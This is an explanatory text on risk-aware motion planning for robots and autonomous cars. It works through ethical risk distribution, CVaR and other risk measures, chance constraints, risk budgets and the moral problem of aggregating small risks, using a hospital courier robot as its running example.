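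At each time step, the planner generates many trajectories and calculates the risk each one poses to every road user. It sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity and picks the one with the lowest cost from the highest level that contains any. A trajectory that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk drops to a lower level, so the car can use it only if the higher levels are empty. In that case, the planner ignores travel time and comfort and minimises risk alone.

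Risk here is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm to road user A in a collision with B depends mainly on how abruptly A's speed changes:

Δv<sub>A</sub> = m<sub>B</sub> / (m<sub>A</sub> + m<sub>B</sub>) · √(v<sub>A</sub>² + v<sub>B</sub>² − 2v<sub>A</sub>v<sub>B</sub> cos α)

where *m* is mass, *v* is speed and α is the angle of the collision. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a stationary cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, the cyclist's speed changes by 9.4 metres per second and the car's by less than 0.6. A curve fitted to US crash records turns the change in speed into a probability of serious injury, with separate curves for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists.

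Geisslinger and colleagues decline to say whether death is worse than a lifelong injury. Their scale measures the chance of a serious or worse injury, which includes both, so the planner in effect treats them as equal. The planner also ignores age, gender and damage to property.

The collision probabilities at successive moments are not independent, for the same reason as the courier's 30 checks on one person. The planner therefore takes the highest risk at any moment as the risk of the whole trajectory. It then combines the risks of different people in four terms:

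- the average risk over all road users
- the average difference in risk between pairs of road users
- the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is
- a discount for risk to people who are responsible for the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule.

Geisslinger's doctoral thesis, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), illustrates the choice with a car driving between a truck and a cyclist. Moving towards the cyclist increases the cyclist's risk, and moving towards the truck increases the car's. Suppose the car has a risk of 1 unit and the cyclist 4 when the car is near the cyclist, and both have a risk of 3 when it is near the truck. The average risk is lower near the cyclist (2.5 against 3). If the difference between the two risks is added to the average at equal weight, the position near the truck has the lower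 total (3 against 5.5).

The difference term can also favour a position that puts everyone in more danger. A third position that gave both people a risk of 5 would score 5 on these two terms and beat the position near the cyclist, where both people are safer. The score alone would not rule out such a position, though the limit on acceptable risk might.

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their ethical planner with a selfish one, which considered only the car's own risk, in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the car's own risk was similar under both planners, while pedestrians, cyclists and other road users had much lower risks under the ethical one. But in the simulated accidents, the harm to other road users was similar under both. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and to the small number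 of accidents. The simulated road users did not react to the car, so the comparison left out the responsibility term.

They gave all the terms equal weight and argued that society should choose the real weights. For his thesis, Geisslinger ran an experiment and based the weights on participants' preferences. This gives the weights some support, though the participants are not the people the car will meet. Others have since reused parts of the design. For example, *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) penalizes a driving system that learns by trial and error for the average risk and for differences in risk between people.

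*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) reports criticism that the four principles can directly oppose each other in some situations. It also criticizes the planner for estimating every risk from the car's point of view. A car overtaking through another driver's blind spot may have detected enough room to pass, but the other driver cannot predict what it will do. The paper's own planner therefore estimates how uncertain each road user is about the car, and averages the risk from the car's point of view with the risk from theirs.

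In 683 simulated scenarios, this lowered the risk score of each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%, compared with a planner that used only the car's point of view. The car's own risk score rose by 7.5% to 8.7%. The car made nearly the same progress, covering about 52 metres on average at T-junctions under either planner. A planner that used only the others' point of view did worst overall because it put its own car in so much danger. These percentages are changes in the planner's own risk score, not in the number of crashes. Tolksdorf and colleagues also set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, since models that could estimate it are still at an early stage.

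### Four ways to summarise an uncertain cost

All the courier's scores so far are expected costs, which weight each possible cost by its probability. A planner could instead use the worst case, which is the highest cost that could occur, or value at risk (VaR). For a tail share α, VaR is the lowest cost that the outcome exceeds with a probability of no more than α.

VaR<sub>α</sub>(Z) = min{ z : P(Z > z) ≤ α }

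Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean cost over the worst share α of outcomes:

CVaR<sub>α</sub>(Z) = (1/α) ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>α</sup> VaR<sub>τ</sub>(Z) dτ

Papers label the tail in opposite ways, so the mean over the worst 1% may appear as CVaR at 0.01 or at 0.99.

With a price of 1 million seconds for a strike and 3,600 seconds for a missed delivery, the courier's options score as follows:

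| Option | Expected cost | VaR, worst 1% | CVaR, worst 1% | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass at full speed | 160 | **60** | 10,060 | 1,000,060 |
| Pass slowly | **85** | 75 | 1,075 | 1,000,075 |
| Take the detour | 181 | 180 | **280** | 1,000,180 |
| Stay parked | 3,600 | 3,600 | 3,600 | **3,600** |

Each summary leads to a different option, although the probabilities and prices are the same. VaR favors full speed because the chance of a strike is below the 1% cut-off on every route. The worst case favors parking, as before. If parking were not allowed, it would favor full speed, which wastes the least time before the assumed strike.

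Of 10,000 passes at full speed, the worst 1% are 100 passes, including the one strike, so their average cost is 60 + 1,000,000/100 = 10,060 seconds. CVaR has multiplied the penalty for a strike by 100. In this example, a designer could get the same result by raising the penalty to 100 million seconds and using expected cost. An extremely small tail share can also make CVaR behave like the worst case. Over the worst 1 in 10 million passes, every outcome on all three routes is a strike, so CVaR no longer distinguishes between the routes' strike probabilities.

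CVaR is more useful when the costs themselves vary widely, as they do on rough ground. Suppose a robot can cross rubble in 40 seconds but has a 5% chance of getting stuck and taking 400, while a path over firm sand always takes 70 seconds. The rubble takes 58 seconds on average, so an ordinary planner chooses it. But the mean over the worst 10% of outcomes is 220 seconds for the rubble and still 70 for the sand, so a planner that minimizes CVaR at that level chooses the sand. A designer could get the same result by adding a penalty for long delays, but would have to invent a new penalty for each kind of trouble, a practice Majumdar and Pavone call "cost function hacking".

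Fan, Otsu and colleagues (2021) built an off-road planner called *STEP* on this idea. It estimates from sensor data how risky each patch of ground is and how uncertain that estimate is, then uses CVaR to plan a path. Wheeled and legged robots used it in an abandoned subway and a lava tube. These trials showed that a robot can do the calculation while moving, but not that it has the right tail share.

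### Six axioms for a measure of risk

Majumdar and Pavone propose choosing between the summaries by listing the properties a sensible one should have. They imagine an agency that makes a robot's owner deposit enough money to cover the costs the robot may cause. The required deposit, ρ(Z), is the risk of the uncertain cost *Z*. This setup assumes that all costs are in money, so anyone who objects to pricing injuries will disagree with it.

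The first of their six axioms is monotonicity. If one robot does at least as badly as another whatever happens, it must count as at least as risky. Few people would reject this, but it is hard to apply when the robots' behaviour affects what happens. A slow courier robot may meet someone coming through a door after a fast one would already have passed, so the two robots do not face the same events.

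Translation invariance requires that a guaranteed extra cost *c* raise the risk by exactly *c*. A known delay of 60 seconds therefore adds 60 seconds to the score of any delivery. But if a patient needs a drug within five minutes, those 60 seconds may use up the time the courier had in reserve for surprises, so they matter more than they would on a delivery of clean sheets.

Positive homogeneity means that multiplying all costs by a positive number multiplies the risk by the same number. Majumdar and Pavone justify this as a change of units, such as from dollars to cents. But the rule also applies when the actual damage is ten times as large, which may be more than ten times as bad, because a hospital that could pay for one injury might go bankrupt after ten.

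Subadditivity says that two robots together need no larger deposit than the two would need separately:

ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′)

The reasoning is that one robot may do well when the other does badly. This makes sense for the owner's money but less sense for the people nearby, since a safe trip by one robot doesn't help someone the other has hit. Majumdar and Pavone raise another doubt, using the example of a humanoid robot that gets one penalty for leaning over and another for looking away from its target. The robot stands and looks at the same time, so the risk from each penalty alone has no clear meaning.

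Comonotone additivity requires that when two costs always rise and fall together, their combined risk equals the sum of their separate risks. If two couriers fail in the same power cuts, for example, owning both gives no protection. Arguably, two failures at once are even worse than twice one failure, because the ward then gets no medicine at all. A defender of the axiom would reply that the designer should have included that extra damage in the costs.

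Under the last axiom, law invariance, two costs with the same probabilities are equally risky, whichever events cause them. A courier that endangers the same night nurse on every shift therefore counts as no worse than one that spreads the same total risk over the whole staff. Many people would find it unfair to concentrate the risk on one person, and Geisslinger's difference term penalises this.

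The measures that satisfy all six axioms are exactly the weighted averages of CVaRs with different tail shares. These include expected cost, which is CVaR over the worst 100% of outcomes, and the worst case, where the tail share shrinks to zero. The axioms therefore rule out only full speed, the choice under VaR, and leave the designer with the other three choices in the courier's table.

They also interpret CVaR, here the mean over the worst 1%, as the highest expected cost possible if any outcome's true probability may be up to 100 times the stated one. A designer who suspects that the courier's 1 in 10,000 could really be as high as 1 in 100 can therefore use CVaR even if they have no special dislike of bad outcomes.

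### Two rules that go wrong

Robotics papers often use the mean cost plus a multiple of its variance, to penalise unpredictable plans. Majumdar and Pavone show that this can make a robot choose a plan that is never better and sometimes worse. Two controllers face four equally likely disturbances:

| | Costs | Mean | Variance | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First controller | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
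| Second controller | 2, 2, 3, 4 | 2.75 | 0.6875 | 3.4375 |

The rule selects the second controller. Raising the lowest cost from 1 to 2 adds 0.25 to the mean but subtracts 0.5625 from the variance, so the robot gets a better score when its best outcome gets worse, which violates monotonicity. The rule also violates positive homogeneity, because variance grows with the square of the costs. If the designer measures the same costs in units four times as large, the sums become about 0.70 and 0.73, and the rule selects the first controller instead. Majumdar and Pavone list law invariance as the only axiom that the rule satisfies, but it also satisfies translation invariance, since adding a constant to every cost leaves the variance unchanged.

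Their second example shows a flaw in VaR. One plan has a cost of 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. The other has a cost of 1, 1.99 or ten billion, with the same probabilities. For a tail share of 30%, the VaR is 2 for the first plan and 1.99 for the second, so a robot using VaR would accept a 20% chance of a cost of ten billion to save 0.01. CVaR, the mean over the worst 30%, is about 2.7 for the first plan and 6.7 billion for the second, so a robot using CVaR would choose the first.

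VaR also violates subadditivity, which could matter for certifying a fleet. Suppose each of two independent couriers has a 0.6% chance of causing a million-dollar accident. Each courier's VaR for the worst 1% is zero. The chance that at least one of them has an accident is about 1.2%, so the pair's VaR is a million dollars. An owner who certified the couriers one at a time would not have to deposit anything.

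### When a plan looks acceptable later but not now

A robot plans in steps, and a measure that satisfies all six axioms can still rank plans inconsistently from one step to the next. Time consistency rules this out. Suppose two plans incur the same penalty up to the next step. If the measure will then rate the first plan no riskier than the second wherever the robot may be, it should rate the first no riskier now.

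Majumdar and Pavone illustrate the failure with a two-step decision tree. The robot accepts a plan if the mean over the worst two-thirds of the final costs is zero or less. The plan passes this test at both places the robot could reach after one step, but fails it at the start. The following invented numbers have the same effect. The robot is equally likely to reach junction A or junction B, and a cost of −2 means it finishes two units under budget.

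| Where the robot is | Possible final costs | Mean over the worst two-thirds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Junction A | 0 for certain | 0 |
| Junction B | 2, −2 or −2, equally likely | 0 |
| The start | 2 (1 in 6), 0 (1 in 2), −2 (1 in 3) | 0.5 |

At junction B, the worst two-thirds of outcomes contain the cost of 2 and one of the −2s, which cancel out. When the robot evaluates the plan from the start, the worst two-thirds contain the zeros from junction A instead of the −2s, because a cost of 0 is worse than a cost of −2, so nothing cancels the 2. The robot therefore rejects a plan that it would accept at either junction.

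The repair is to nest one-step measures. The planner works backwards and replaces everything after each step with a single risk value before assessing the step before it:

ρ(Z<sub>1</sub> + ρ(Z<sub>2</sub> + ρ(Z<sub>3</sub> + …)))

In the example, both junctions have a value of 0, so the start also has a value of 0 and the robot accepts the plan.

But the nested number is hard to interpret. With two steps, it is the mean of the worst two-thirds of values that are each a mean over the worst two-thirds of outcomes. Nesting also compounds the caution at each step. Suppose a strike needs two events in a row, each with a probability of 1%. The expected cost counts the strike at its true probability of 1 in 10,000. CVaR over the worst 10% of whole journeys counts it as 1 in 1,000, while nesting the same CVaR over both steps counts it as 1 in 100. Over a long journey, a tail share that seemed moderate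 could stop the robot from moving.

Majumdar and Pavone favour nesting anyway, and leave open whether a measure could be both consistent and easy to interpret. Expected cost is both, because the mean of the later means is the overall mean. A designer who wants more caution about a yes-or-no harm like the courier's strike could therefore keep using expected cost and raise the penalty for that harm.

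### Tail risk in the robot's belief

The designer of a POMDP planner also has to choose which uncertainty CVaR should apply to. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, distinguish three possibilities. Static CVaR applies to the total cost of the run. Iterated CVaR is the nested kind, and applies at each step to the beliefs that the robot might hold next. Both still average the immediate cost over the robot's present belief, which can hide a dangerous state that has a small probability. Their own method applies CVaR there:

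c<sub>α</sub>(b, a) = CVaR<sub>α</sub>[c(x, a)], with *x* drawn from the belief *b*

The planner then adds up the expected values of these costs over future steps as usual.

When the courier puts the probability of a person behind the door at 1% and the tail share is also 1%, the tail contains only the state in which someone is there. The planner therefore scores the slow pass as if a person were certainly there, at 1,075 seconds, and takes the detour, which scores 181 seconds. If the corridor is quiet and the camera then sees nobody, the probability of a person falls to about 0.02%. The slow pass now scores about 96 seconds, and the courier takes it. Gathering evidence can thus make the robot less cautious, which it could not do under a true worst-case rule.

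An existing POMDP planner needs only a new cost calculation to use this method. Static CVaR is harder to compute because the planner must track the distribution of total costs. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) speeds up the static calculation with a simplified model that gives upper and lower bounds on each action's CVaR. The planner can discard an action once the bounds show that another is better.

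For the method based on the present belief, Pariente and Indelman ran 500 simulated episodes of each of four tasks, with a tail share of 10%. They tested it on top of two standard planners. These are the results for one of the planners on two of the tasks:

| Task | Costs used | Dangerous encounters per episode | Reached the goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chasing a target | Expected cost | 4.03 | 100% |
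| | Iterated CVaR | 0.02 | 100% |
| | CVaR over the present belief | 0.04 | 100% |
| Pushing an object | Expected cost | 2.79 | 64% |
| | Iterated CVaR | 2.18 | 71% |
| | CVaR over the present belief | 1.66 | 33% |

The chase suits CVaR unusually well. Its danger zones give a reward of 10 nine times in ten and a loss of 90 otherwise, which averages zero, so a planner using expected cost gains nothing by avoiding them. In the pushing task, where the object has to go close to an obstacle, the new method cut collisions by about 40% but reached the goal half as often. The planner made detours or gave up, which is a milder form of the freezing robot problem. Pariente and Indelman regard this as the expected result of choosing a 10% tail, and suggest that a larger tail would recover some of the lost goals.

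Iterated CVaR looks like the better compromise in this table, but with the other standard planner it had more collisions than expected cost did (3.60 against 2.83) and reached the goal less often. The new method minimises the same quantity that the paper uses as its main score, so the counts of dangerous encounters are a fairer comparison. The new method had fewer of these encounters than expected cost on all four tasks with both planners.

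Pariente and Indelman note that a measure applied step by step can underestimate the risk of a whole journey when bad steps tend to occur together. The method also depends on how the planner stores its belief. These tests used a set of 200 particles, and if none of the particles includes a rare hazard, the planner will not account for it, whatever tail share the designer has chosen.

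## Limits on the probability of harm

A hospital that doesn't want to assign a value to an injury can instead use a chance constraint, a rule that the probability of a stated harm must not exceed a set limit. The planner discards every option that breaks the rule, then picks the best of the rest by time or cost alone.

Suppose the hospital allows at most a 5 in 100,000 chance of a strike per delivery. The chance of a strike, per 100,000 deliveries, depends on what the courier has heard:

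| Option | Time | Before listening | After voices | After silence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass at full speed | 60 s | 10 | 168 | **4.1** |
| Pass slowly | 75 s | **1** | 17 | 0.4 |
| Take the detour | 180 s | 0.1 | **0.1** | 0.1 |

The bold figures mark the fastest option within the limit. Before listening, the courier passes slowly. If it hears voices, it takes the detour, and if it hears nothing, it passes at full speed, which is just within the limit. If the courier can also stop and look, then after hearing voices, looking first and passing slowly if the camera detects nobody is better than taking the detour. This plan carries a 0.8 in 100,000 chance of a strike and takes about 82 seconds on average.

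In *Epsilon-Safe Planning* (2013, first published in 1994), Goldman and Boddy took the idea of a probability limit from engineers of risky systems. When these engineers find it infeasible or undesirable to put a value on every outcome, they set a maximum failure rate. A chance constraint on cost caps value at risk, so it too ignores how severe an unlikely harm would be. A hospital can reduce this problem by setting separate limits on the probability of bruises and of broken bones.

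### Each step or the whole mission

For a plan with steps 1 to *N*, a limit on each step requires

P(harm at step k) ≤ δ for every k

A limit on the whole mission, or joint chance constraint, requires

P(harm at any step from 1 to N) ≤ Δ

The limit on each step is easier to compute, but its strictness depends on how short the designer makes the steps. Suppose the courier takes three seconds to pass the doorway at full speed and plans ten times a second. If the 10 in 100,000 chance of a strike is spread evenly over the 30 steps, the chance at each step is about 0.33 in 100,000. A limit of 5 in 100,000 per step would then allow full speed, or even an option fifteen times as dangerous.

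Jasour, Daddi and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-aware Integrated Task and Motion Planning for Versatile Snake Robots*, limited the probability of harm at each step for a NASA snake robot. The robot's sensors are so close to the ground that it moves without seeing and stops occasionally to raise its head and scan. The planner chooses the path and the scans together, keeping the probability of being inside an obstacle below 10% at each step. In 25 simulated runs on each of three maps, the robot reached the goal 100%, 100% and 84% of the time. With a planner that chose the path first and the scans afterwards, it reached the goal 72%, 88% and 64% of the time.

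The 10% limit applies to each step, so the chance of a collision over a whole run can exceed 10%. Ten independent steps at the limit would give a 65% chance of at least one collision. The planner also assumes that the robot will be exactly at its predicted position at each scan. Jasour and colleagues acknowledge that this breaks the safety guarantee, and they have the robot replan after every scan to compensate.

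Limits at single moments cause the same problem for controllers that correct a robot's motion many times a second. Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026), in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, instead limit the probability of harm over a whole period, using held-out data to set the margin. They keep this safety check separate from the search for a route, because avoiding a collision requires fast reactions and reaching a goal requires planning far ahead. They report that this approach is safer and completes more tasks than planners that handle everything in one search.

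### Adding up the steps

The exact probability of harm over a mission depends on how the steps affect each other. Adding the probabilities of harm at each step gives an upper bound even when those effects are unknown. Let I<sub>k</sub> be 1 if harm happens at step *k* and 0 otherwise.

1. Harm happens somewhere in the mission exactly when I<sub>1</sub> + … + I<sub>N</sub> is at least 1.
2. The probability that this count is at least 1 cannot exceed its mean, because a mission with harm adds at least 1 to the count and a mission without harm adds 0.
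3. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, even if the steps are dependent, and the mean of I<sub>k</sub> is P(harm at step k).

So

P(harm at any step) ≤ Σ<sub>k</sub> P(harm at step k)

This is Boole's inequality. A planner that keeps the sum at or below Δ meets the mission limit.

In *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming*, Ono and colleagues measured how much caution this adds, using 10,000 simulated runs for each of three limits on one map. With a limit of 10%, the sum was 8.70% and the robot failed in 8.05% of runs. With a limit of 1%, the figures were 0.95% and 0.81%, and with a limit of 0.1%, they were 0.09% and 0.06%. But the disturbances in these runs were independent from step to step, which helps keep the sum close to the true probability. If the courier's 30 checks on one person all share the same position error, the sum is 30 times the true probability, and the planner may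 reject a pass that meets the limit.

The bound does not help with backup plans, which fail only if several things go wrong together. Goldman and Boddy describe a skier who can drive to either of two resorts. There is a 10% chance of a blizzard. In a blizzard, each road has a 10% chance of being open; otherwise, each has a 99.9% chance. The chance that both roads are closed is 8.1%, because the same blizzard affects both. Treating the roads as independent gives only 0.8%, so a planner with a 1% limit would wrongly accept the plan unless its model included the weather.

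### Dividing the risk budget

When a limit covers the whole mission, the planner has a risk budget, a total probability of harm to divide among the steps. Suppose the courier's route passes its usual doorway and then a busier one, where someone is present 5% of the time. The probability of harm from a slow pass is 1 in 100,000 at the usual doorway and 5 in 100,000 at the busier one, and the budget is 6 in 100,000. An even split allows 3 in 100,000 at each doorway, which rules out a slow pass at the busier one and forces a detour. If the planner instead allots 1 in 100,000 to the usual doorway and 5 in 100,000 to the busier one, the courier can pass both slowly.

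With continuously variable speeds, the best split follows from a Lagrange multiplier λ. If t<sub>i</sub>(δ<sub>i</sub>) is the time step *i* takes with a share δ<sub>i</sub> of the budget, the planner minimises

Σ<sub>i</sub> t<sub>i</sub>(δ<sub>i</sub>) + λ · (Σ<sub>i</sub> δ<sub>i</sub> − Δ)

When the planner has divided its risk budget to minimize total time, a little more risk saves the same amount of time at every step. Otherwise, it could save time by moving some of the budget from one step to another.

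For example, suppose the probability of a strike is proportional to speed and to how often someone is present. A doorway that is four times as busy as another should then get only twice the budget, so the robot should pass through it at half the speed it uses for the quieter one. If the budget were split evenly, the robot would have to pass through the busier doorway at a quarter of the speed it uses for the quieter one, and the two passes together would take about 11% longer.

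Ono, Williams and Blackmore found in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) that earlier planners were too conservative when they divided the allowed risk equally among steps, so their planner optimises the shares along with the path. In one of their examples, a passenger in an automated aircraft allows a 1% chance of missing the itinerary but only a 0.0001% chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone. Ono and Williams's 2008 method starts with equal shares and plans a path. It then moves risk from steps that don't use their full share to steps where the limit restricts the robot, and plans again.

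### The price implied by a limit

Dynamic programming, the method of planning backwards from the end, needs costs that add up over the steps. The probability of at least one harm doesn't add up in this way, but Boole's sum does. Using the sum turns the problem into a constrained MDP, an MDP with a limit on an expected total. Ono and colleagues solve it like this:

1. Plan without any price on harm. If the result meets the limit, use it.
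2. Plan only to minimise the expected number of harms. If even this exceeds the limit, report that the method has found no acceptable plan.
3. Otherwise, choose a price λ, plan as if each harm cost that much, and add up the probabilities of harm.
4. Raise λ if the sum is above the limit and lower it if it is below. Repeat until the range of possible prices is narrow, then keep a plan that meets the limit.

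The search typically takes 10 to 30 rounds. A test simulated a Mars landing using real terrain data. The lander could correct its course three times, and the aim was to minimize the distance the rover would then have to drive to visit its scientific targets.

| Limit on failure | Implied price of a failed landing | Calculated probability of failure | Expected drive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 725 m of driving | 0.990% | 637.8 m |
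| 0.1% | 801 m | 0.016% | 644.8 m |
| 0.01% | 911 m | 0.0094% | 645.5 m |

With the 1% limit, the planner in effect treats losing the lander as no worse than 725 metres of extra driving. A mission team would probably not accept that penalty as high enough. A limit ten times stricter adds only 7 metres to the expected drive, so checking the implied penalty is a useful way to spot a limit that may be too loose. At the 0.1% limit, the calculated probability is well below the limit because the best landing site jumps from one target to another, and no penalty gives a plan with a probability of exactly 0.1%.

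When every delivery has its own limit on the probability of harm, no single weight on a strike, measured in seconds of delay, can account for all the courier's choices. After silence, the courier passes at full speed, which makes sense only if a strike counts as less than about 400,000 seconds. After voices, it takes the detour instead of passing slowly, which makes sense only if a strike counts as more than about 630,000 seconds. Under this limit, deliveries take 64.3 seconds on average, with 4.0 strikes per 100,000 deliveries. If the courier instead passed slowly after voices and on about a quarter of the quiet deliveries, the average time would be the same, with only 3.7 strikes per 100,000. But this would give up the cap on each delivery's risk, and anyone in the room on a delivery with voices would face more danger.

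Averaging the limit over deliveries has another odd result. If the courier doesn't listen, it can pass at full speed on four deliveries in nine and slowly on the other five, because its average risk is then exactly 5 in 100,000. The best policy in a constrained MDP is often a mixture like this.

In *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation*, Arief, Akarma and Irfan (2026) let a simulated warehouse robot learn a penalty for contact as it works. The robot can drive through an area where people are picking goods or go round it. The penalty rises after each contact and falls slightly after each trip without one. As the researchers tightened the limit on the contact rate from 30% to 2%, the average rate fell from 26.8% to 1.1%, and the average cost of a trip rose from 22.4 to 34.0. The average rate stayed within every limit tested, but at intermediate limits the rate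 in individual test environments could exceed the limit.

This method needs contacts with people to learn from. A courier robot that kept exactly to its limit would strike someone once in 20,000 deliveries, so a strike would rarely occur to raise the penalty.

### Limits when the state is hidden

The dynamic programming method above assumes that the robot always knows its state. Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016) developed RAO*, a search algorithm for POMDPs with chance constraints. It calculates the probability of failure from a belief *b* under a given plan as

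F(b) = r(b) + (1 − r(b)) · Σ<sub>o</sub> P(o | b, a, no failure yet) · F(b<sub>o</sub>)

Here r(b) is the probability that the robot is already in a failure state. The sum covers the possible observations *o* after the planned action *a*, and b<sub>o</sub> is the updated belief if nothing has yet gone wrong. Boole's sum can count the same mission as a failure twice, and the factor 1 − r(b) prevents this.

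RAO* builds a tree of actions and observations. For parts of the tree it has not explored, it uses optimistic estimates, which never understate the reward or overstate the risk. If a plan exceeds the risk limit even under these estimates, RAO* can discard it without exploring the rest. Large problems still take a lot of computation.

Suppose the courier plans to pass at full speed after silence and slowly after voices. It hears voices on 3.57% of deliveries, and nothing can go wrong while it listens, so r(b) is zero at the start. In strikes per 100,000 deliveries,

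F = 0.0357 × 16.8 + 0.9643 × 4.15 ≈ 4.6

The plan meets the limit of 5 in 100,000 when the courier sets off. But if the courier then hears voices, the slow pass has a 17 in 100,000 chance of a strike, more than three times the limit. A limit that applies only at the start allows this because voices are rare, while one that applies again after every observation would make the courier take the detour.

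### A rover in permanent shadow

In *Safe Mission-Level Path Planning for Exploration of Lunar Shadowed Regions*, Lamarre, Malhotra and Kelly (2024) apply the limit at later points in the plan too. Their simulated solar-powered rover visits scientific sites near the Moon's south pole, some of them permanently dark. It has a fault every 5 km on average, and each fault stops it for ten hours. If a fault stops it in the dark, its battery may run down before it can get back to sunlight.

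A planner that ignored faults produced a 53.4-hour route on which the probability of losing the rover reached 23%. With that probability limited to 2%, the new route took 55.9 hours and the probability peaked at 1.7%. The rover drove about half a kilometre further and spent slightly longer in the sun.

The researchers then simulated 10,000 missions with random faults, replanning after each fault. The rover failed in 1.5% of them and scored 2.77 on average, roughly the number of sites visited. The dynamic programming method of Ono and colleagues did slightly better, with a failure rate of 0.8% and a score of 2.79, but it took about two hours to compute a policy, compared with half an hour for the new method's first plan. The fault rate was known and constant in these simulations, so they don't show how well either method performs when the estimated fault rate is wrong.

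### When no plan meets the limit

A robot still has to act when its planning program finds no acceptable plan. Lamarre and colleagues compute a recovery policy for a rover in advance. If no plan meets the limit after a fault, the rover follows this policy, which gives up the remaining sites and maximises the rover's chance of reaching safety.

If the limit were 1 in 10 million, even the detour would be too dangerous, but the courier could park instead. However, if somebody steps out when the courier is halfway past the doorway, braking and swerving may both carry more than a 5 in 100,000 chance of hitting someone. When no option meets the limit, the planner should choose the one least likely to cause harm. The hospital should also record how often this happens, because the limit offers little protection if the courier often has to exceed it.

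Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, study systems that have to learn how their actions affect the world. Such systems often limit an average cost, which can hide rare bad runs. For example, a robot that blocks a fire exit for 30 minutes on two of every 100 deliveries averages only 0.6 minutes per delivery. Lu and Yi instead limit the probability that the total cost of a run exceeds an allowance. Their method tracks how much of the allowance remains and calculates the probability of exceeding it under the worst transition probabilities that are plausible given the data. When there is too little data, sometimes no plan meets the limit.

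If no policy passes this test, the program returns "unresolved". More data may settle the question. The amount needed to certify a policy grows with the inverse square of the safety margin, so halving the margin requires about four times as much data. Lu and Yi tested the method on artificial problems and on energy storage in a power grid, so its value for robots is still unproven.

### Renewing the budget by mistake

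Most robots replan as they go, and a planner can exceed a mission's risk limit if it starts each new plan with a full budget. Suppose the courier has to pass ten doorways like its usual one, with a risk budget of 10 in 100,000 for the whole route. It can stay within that budget by passing all ten slowly. But if the planner looks only as far as the next doorway and renews the budget each time, it will allow full speed at every one, and the total risk will be about 100 in 100,000, ten times the limit.

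Looking ahead to the end of the route reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The courier passes nine doorways slowly, then finds one doorway left and a full budget of 10 in 100,000, so it speeds up. Its total risk for the route is 19 in 100,000, although every plan met the limit when the courier made it.

The planner should carry forward only what remains. If a step had a probability *r* of harm and passed safely, the limit for the rest of the mission becomes

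Δ′ = (Δ − r) / (1 − r)

After one slow pass, the remaining risk allowance is just over 9 in 100,000. The risk from that pass still counts even if it caused no harm, because the hospital set a limit on the whole route before the courier left. Resetting the allowance after every safe pass would break that limit.

Lamarre and colleagues' planner applies the same 2% limit again after every fault, so the total risk of failure could in principle exceed 2%. Suppose a fault is certain, and is equally likely to leave the rover where retreat always succeeds or where it fails 4% of the time. The original plan, to retreat after the fault, has a 2% chance of failure. If the rover instead starts another excursion with a 2% risk from the safe position, the total rises to 3%. The total stayed below 2% in their simulations, but the method doesn't guarantee that it will.

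### A thousand deliveries

The same problem arises between deliveries, because a limit on each one says nothing about how many there will be. If the deliveries are independent, the chance of at least one strike grows like this:

| Option | 1,000 deliveries | One year (36,500 deliveries) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass at full speed | 9.5% | 97% |
| Pass slowly | 1.0% | 31% |
| Take the detour | 0.1% | 3.6% |

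A hospital that limited the chance of its courier robot hitting someone to 1% a year would have to stop using the robot, since even the detour carries a higher risk than that. If the hospital had two robots, each would be allowed half the yearly risk, although the doorway would be no more dangerous than before. Across a thousand such hospitals, robots that always passed slowly would hit about 365 people a year, even though every delivery stayed within the per-delivery limit.

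Philosophers have discussed this problem for moral rules that forbid some harm whatever the benefit. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith 2006) describes a skier about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people, who can be saved only by shooting the skier. Shooting might be permissible if the skier means to kill them, but an absolute rule forbids killing an innocent person. If the skier is very likely guilty, the rule presumably allows the shot. But if two such skiers threaten two groups, each skier may be likely enough to be guilty for the rule to allow each shot, while the chance that at least one is innocent is too high for it to allow both.

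Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, develops the same difficulty for any theory that ranks one kind of reason absolutely above another. Applied to the courier, the argument runs:

1. It is wrong to injure someone to save time, however much time it saves.
2. A small enough chance of injury does not make an act wrong, or almost every act would be.
3. There is therefore a threshold, say 5 in 100,000, above which the risk is wrong whatever the benefit.
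4. One slow pass carries 1 in 100,000, so it is permissible. Six carry 6 in 100,000 together.
5. The threshold applies to the six passes together as well as to each one.
6. If each of several acts is permissible, doing all of them is permissible.

Premises 3 to 5 imply that the six passes together are wrong, while premise 6 implies that they are permissible. Setting the threshold at zero avoids the contradiction but would forbid almost everything. Applying the rule only when harm is certain also avoids it, but then the rule would hardly ever apply.

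Premise 6 is probably the weakest. A doctor can reasonably approve one X-ray and refuse the twentieth, because the case for each X-ray depends on how many others there are. But someone has to decide which acts to refuse. The courier's sixth pass is no more dangerous than its first, and if the courier reached a yearly limit on risk by November, the wards would get no deliveries in December.

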